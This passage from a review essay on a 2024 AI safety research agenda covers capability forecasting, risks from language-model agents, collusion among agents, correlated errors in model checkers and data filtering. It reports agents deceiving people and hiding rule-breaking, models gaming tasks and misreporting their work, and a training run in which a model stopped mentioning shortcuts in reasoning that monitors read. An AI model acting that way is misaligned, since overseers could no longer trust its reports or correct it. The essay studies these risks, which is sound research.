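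A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and succeeds at each one independently with probability p. Its chance of completing the task is p^10. At 80% per step it completes the task 11% of the time, at 90% it does so 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. A test that gives credit for each step shows steady progress from 80% to 99%, while a test of the whole task shows a sharp rise from 11% to 90%. The whole-task test is the relevant one for a user who needs a working program.

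Anwar and colleagues accept that a smooth measure shows that learning is predictable in principle. But the measure is useful for forecasting only if researchers identify it before the jump and show that it tracks the capability. They doubt that anyone has shown this for the measures proposed so far, or that suitable measures exist for every capability called emergent. For many important capabilities, nobody knows the right list of steps.

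Even with the right list, small errors in forecasting the success rate per step become large errors over a whole task. If a forecaster expects 97% success per step and the next model reaches 99%, the forecast for the ten-step task is 74%, but the actual rate is 90%. For a task with 100 steps, the forecast is 5% and the actual rate is 37%. The calculation also assumes that a model never notices and corrects a mistake. If it does, the actual rates would differ from these figures too.

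Much of the dispute is therefore about what "emergent" should mean, and none of the studies the agenda discusses defines the word precisely. For safety, the important disagreement is over whether anyone can find the right measure in time.

### How far ahead can a task forecast reach?

Later research supports the agenda's view that single tasks are harder to predict than overall loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. In the best case, performance y follows a curve such as

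y = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where x measures how badly the model predicts a separate sample of text. A forecaster fits a, b and c on small models and reads off the result for a larger one. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. On the rest, performance fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

The results also depended on seemingly minor choices. On one question-answering benchmark, a different training dataset looked better when the researchers measured x on computer code instead of web pages. Performance on a test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

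The 39% figure depends on the data and methods used. Lourie and colleagues reused data from just two projects, and they expect that better methods might make such forecasts more reliable. Some tasks may also look trendless only because the models tested were too similar; on one benchmark, the trend became clear across a wider range of models. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. It also reports that pretraining loss tracks capability quite closely across model sizes and designs, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A developer can keep the data fixed across a series of small models, but an outsider comparing different companies' models usually can't.

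How far a forecast extends beyond the data also matters. Anwar and colleagues discuss two methods for fitting irregular curves, one of which Krueger co-developed. Both had been tested only on models with up to twice the resources of those used for the fit. They suggest a much stricter standard, used elsewhere in science, that a power law should hold over at least a hundredfold range before anyone relies on it. Researchers have reported a power law for code generation that meets this standard, holding across ten orders of magnitude of computing power. On other tasks, even a clear trend can mislead. In a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, the decline on almost every winning task later reversed in the largest models.

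### Reasoning and the record of forecasts

Reasoning was one of the least certain cases in 2024, when Anwar and colleagues asked whether its failures were fundamental or would disappear with scale and better training. Theory already gave some grounds for optimism. In a single pass, a transformer cannot work out in general whether two points in a network are connected. But if it can write down and use a polynomial number of intermediate steps, it can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Models trained to reason have since gone far beyond what critics then thought likely. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution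 to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The limits on mathematical reasoning that worried researchers in 2024 were therefore not fundamental. Reasoning from evidence to an explanation still goes wrong in odd ways. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which caps how much text a model may produce, so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, and then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing.

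Very few people predicted AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd, a writer on AI who scored 18 months of forecasts, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

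This is good evidence that people forecast particular capabilities badly, but weaker evidence that nobody could have done better. Todd says he often placed his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and that progress stayed on the faster one. Someone who had extended the recent trend would have come closer. He also did better on a broader measure, the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability, as estimated by the research organisation METR. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, which models reached in April, while his forecast of six hours still looked on track in October. That fits the agenda's contrast between predictable overall progress and unpredictable particulars, though one measure can't establish it.

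Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, made detailed predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the people behind it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Forecasters also had to guess how much companies would spend and what they would invent, so their errors do not directly test scaling laws. For safety, though, the direction of an error matters more than its source, because a developer who expects a dangerous capability in 2030 is unlikely to have safeguards ready if it arrives in 2026.

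## What changes when models act, alone or in groups, and what does safety cost?

An LLM agent is a language model that plans and acts with little supervision, usually with tools such as a web browser or command line. A chatbot's faulty code does no harm until someone runs it, but an agent can run the code itself. Anwar and colleagues expected this independence to create risks that nobody yet understood well, and they discussed five sources of these risks.

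### Five sources of risk in agents

**Learning during use.** In-context learning lets an agent's behaviour change as it takes in results and feedback, and many designs add a memory that carries lessons from one task to the next. Tests done at release therefore don't cover how the agent behaves a month later. It was also unclear what makes agents improve with use. One 2023 agent's performance collapsed when its designers replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 may have been better at learning from feedback or more capable in general.

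When people give an agent instructions, they don't list everything that should stay as it is, because the list would never end. Suppose a user tells an agent to free 50 gigabytes of disk space, and it deletes the backups because they are the largest files. The agent has done what the user asked, but the user would never have agreed to the deletion. The agent could ask before it deletes anything, or prefer actions that it can reverse. Either habit makes it slower, and asking only helps if the agent can tell when it is unsure, because an agent that is confident the backups are useless won't ask.

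**Pursuit of goals.** Deception, self-preservation and gaining power are useful for many goals, so an agent may resort to them without anyone intending it. The evidence available in 2024 came from models that are now old. Agents sought power in text adventure games. In another test, an agent based on GPT-4 deceived people to complete its task, continued after learning that this was illegal, and tried to cover it up. Prompts and finetuning reduced such behaviour somewhat.

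Agents are hard to oversee because people cannot watch every step an agent takes, tend to approve of answers that flatter them, and struggle to judge work they couldn't do themselves. A misaligned agent might also try to evade monitoring.

Each new tool an agent can use increases the damage its mistakes can do. Developers can test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment, but a realistic one takes a long time to build. They can also have a second language model simulate the tools, which is quicker to set up but less accurate. Either method can miss risks. For example, a test on a simulated disk with no backups can't show whether the agent would delete them.

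### What later tests found

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a test of a currency-conversion agent from an official tutorial, running on Google's Gemini 3. When a tool returned something unexpected, the model broke an explicit rule in its instructions and concealed this from the user. In its written reasoning, the model had identified the rule and recognised that it could comply by refusing safely. Nobody had attacked the agent or tried to provoke it. The test covered only one setup, so it shows that such behaviour can happen in an ordinary task but not how common it is.

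An agent can mislead its user without planning to. *Why do models task game?*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models that cheat more on agent tasks also make up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. Both could come from a general tendency to bluff, or from something else the models share, such as their developers' priorities. In its reasoning, a model that misrepresented its work often just announced a summary of what it had done, without any plan to deceive, so an overseer who searched the reasoning for bad intentions would have missed these cases.

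Reading a model's reasoning is still one of the few ways to see why an agent did something, and a training run at Google shows how a developer can spoil it. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by accident. The figures come from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

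- terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that are typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If the last two figures describe the same set of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

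When the reasoning was hidden from the training process in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The comparable run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

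### How well-behaved agents can do badly together

Agents that each serve their own user well can leave all the users worse off. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Suppose Ana and Ben both have such assistants, and score their evenings as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

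| | Ben's assistant books one table | Ben's assistant books many |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant books one table** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 4 |
| **Ana's assistant books many** | Ana 4, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Whatever Ben's assistant does, Ana gets one more point if hers books many tables. The same is true for Ben. Both assistants therefore book many tables, and each user gets 1 point instead of 3. Neither assistant has malfunctioned, and testing either one alone would have revealed no problem.

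Hammond, also a co-author of the 2024 agenda, and his colleagues call this kind of failure "conflict". They distinguish it from miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should compete.

They demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5. They finetuned one on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The finetuned pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model was following a good rule.

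On conflict, Anwar and co-authors cite GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Both results come from models that are now well out of date. Better models will probably coordinate better, since they can communicate and predict each other's actions. Hammond and colleagues do not expect conflict and collusion to disappear in the same way, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the outcome that people want, and more capable agents would only pursue those objectives more effectively.

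Even relatively simple pricing software has colluded in real markets, and Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations as one case. Anwar and colleagues report that language models can also come to collude if hidden cooperation helps them do their joint task, even when they have no explicit incentive and their instructions forbid it. Three of the agenda's nine questions about groups are about how to test for collusion, detect it and train agents to avoid it. Researchers have begun to work on testing and detection, for example in *Colosseum* (2026), which is about auditing groups of cooperating agents for collusion.

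A group of models may also be able to do something that none of them can do alone. If that ability is dangerous, testing the models individually will not reveal it.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A common safeguard is to have several models check the same work. Suppose each of five checkers misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, all five miss a given fault one time in 100,000 (0.1^5), but if they are identical and make the same errors, they all miss it one time in ten.

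Even a little overlap in what the checkers miss removes most of the benefit of using several. Suppose all five miss the same 1% of faults and make their other errors independently. Together they now miss about one fault in 100, a thousand times as many as independent checkers would, and a sixth checker with the same blind spot would barely help. Anwar and colleagues worried about this because so many deployed systems derive from the same few pretrained models.

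Later measurements show that models from different companies share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, using one to check another may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

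This also affects models that grade or monitor other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Some of the agreement may arise because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, and some arises because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions on one benchmark. In some cases, nearly all of them chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed.

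Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting wrong answers by comparing each pair of models with the rest of their sample. They also tried to predict which models would fail together. They compressed 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts with an ordinary compression program, first separately and then in pairs. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share many patterns. They then corrected for how often each character appeared.

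Across ten benchmarks, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared failure, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The least similar pairs scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared failure, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

This helps somewhat with question 57, on how to measure and reduce correlated failure. Anwar and colleagues suggested making agents more diverse through finetuning or by giving them different personalities or ethical principles. The compression measure might show whether such changes affect more than style. But Tieman and Markou tested models without tools, and a correlation across existing models doesn't show that making two models write differently would make them fail differently.

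### Do lessons from older agents carry over?

Researchers have studied conflicts like the one between Ana's and Ben's assistants for decades, often with agents that learn games by reinforcement learning. They found several remedies, including binding contracts, reputations and payments between agents. Anwar and colleagues doubted that these would transfer directly to LLMs, which are far larger than the older agents, learn mostly from human text rather than rewards, and lack the explicit objective that researchers could read and adjust in those agents. LLMs also pick up human biases, so they may not respond to incentives as a simple reward-maximiser would. Still, early experiments suggested that some of the remedies make LLM agents more cooperative.

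Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for instance, describes additional reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. This makes the two kinds of agent less different in how they learn their skills.

The contrast may hold up better for how they behave towards others. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised finetuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and not from stages like reinforcement learning. The finding is informal and covers one family of models. Still, training a model to prove theorems rewards it for correct proofs and gives it no practice in bargaining or sharing. The older remedies are probably worth testing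 again on current agents, but they may not work.

### What does safety cost?

Many safeguards make a system less useful. An agent that asks before every deletion will never destroy the backups by surprise, but it will also interrupt its user all day. Many researchers call such a cost an "alignment tax". Anwar and colleagues avoid the phrase because it treats alignment and safety as the same thing, and because it suggests that a developer who pays the tax will get an aligned system. They write of safety-performance trade-offs instead, and describe three "knobs" that a designer could turn:

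- **Knowledge.** A model that knows little about dangerous biology is less able to help someone make a weapon, but may also be less useful to a doctor.
- **Tools.** An agent that can read files but not delete them can't destroy the backups. It can't free any disk space either.
- **Freedom of method.** A user can tell an agent how to do a task as well as what to achieve. This prevents unpleasant surprises, but also good ideas that the user hadn't thought of.

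The last of these can greatly reduce an agent's performance when the instructions are bad. According to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind gave an agent plausible but wrong advice on how to do its tasks, and its pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the agent to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. The experiment did not measure the effect of good instructions, which would presumably reduce performance less.

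Researchers disagree about whether such trade-offs are fundamental. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, made models both more helpful and more harmless than the standard method of the time did. But people can use the same knowledge of biology to develop medicines or weapons, and some researchers argue that assuring the safety of LLMs will require large sacrifices in performance.

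These positions are more compatible than they look. Replacing a poor method with a better one can improve both safety and usefulness, as Constitutional AI did. Once developers have the best available method, improving one may still reduce the other. How far current systems are from that point matters in practice and probably differs between kinds of harm.

These questions are hard to answer without good measures of safety. In 2024, developers mostly measured harmlessness, meaning how rarely a model gave answers that human raters considered harmful. This measure suits chatbots better than agents, which can give polite answers while their actions do damage. Developers also ranked models by how often raters preferred one model's answers to another's. These rankings are unreliable when models are closely matched, and they can be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. They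 are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, which hardly affect an average.

### Keeping a model ignorant

Anwar and colleagues asked whether developers could build "savants", models that excel in some fields and know almost nothing about dangerous ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept those judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

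The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted relearning the missing subject during 10,000 steps of further training on it, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. This matters most for developers who publish their models' parameters, since anyone can then retrain the model and nobody can recall the copies.

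This evidence suggests that dangerous knowledge can be kept out of a model with little sacrifice, but the models were small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. A much more capable model might be able to work out some of what its training data left out. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web might find what it never learned. Disrupting the model's internal processing of such material helped prevent it from using information in the prompt, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

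Another approach is to leave the knowledge in the model and control who can use it. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The trade-off can therefore differ between users of the same underlying model.

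Wrongful refusals are one reason to separate users this way. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Disproportionately many of these wrongful refusals would probably fall on biologists and security researchers, because their ordinary questions look most like dangerous ones. Checking who they are lets the developer relax the safeguard for them without relaxing it for everyone.

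The drawback is that the model still contains the dangerous knowledge if a safeguard fails or the wrong person gets access. A model trained on filtered data avoids much of that risk, but it also lacks knowledge that legitimate researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their models' parameters private could combine the two approaches by filtering the training data, then letting trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. The model would be useful to them because it can use information from its prompt, an ability that is a weakness when anyone can supply the information.
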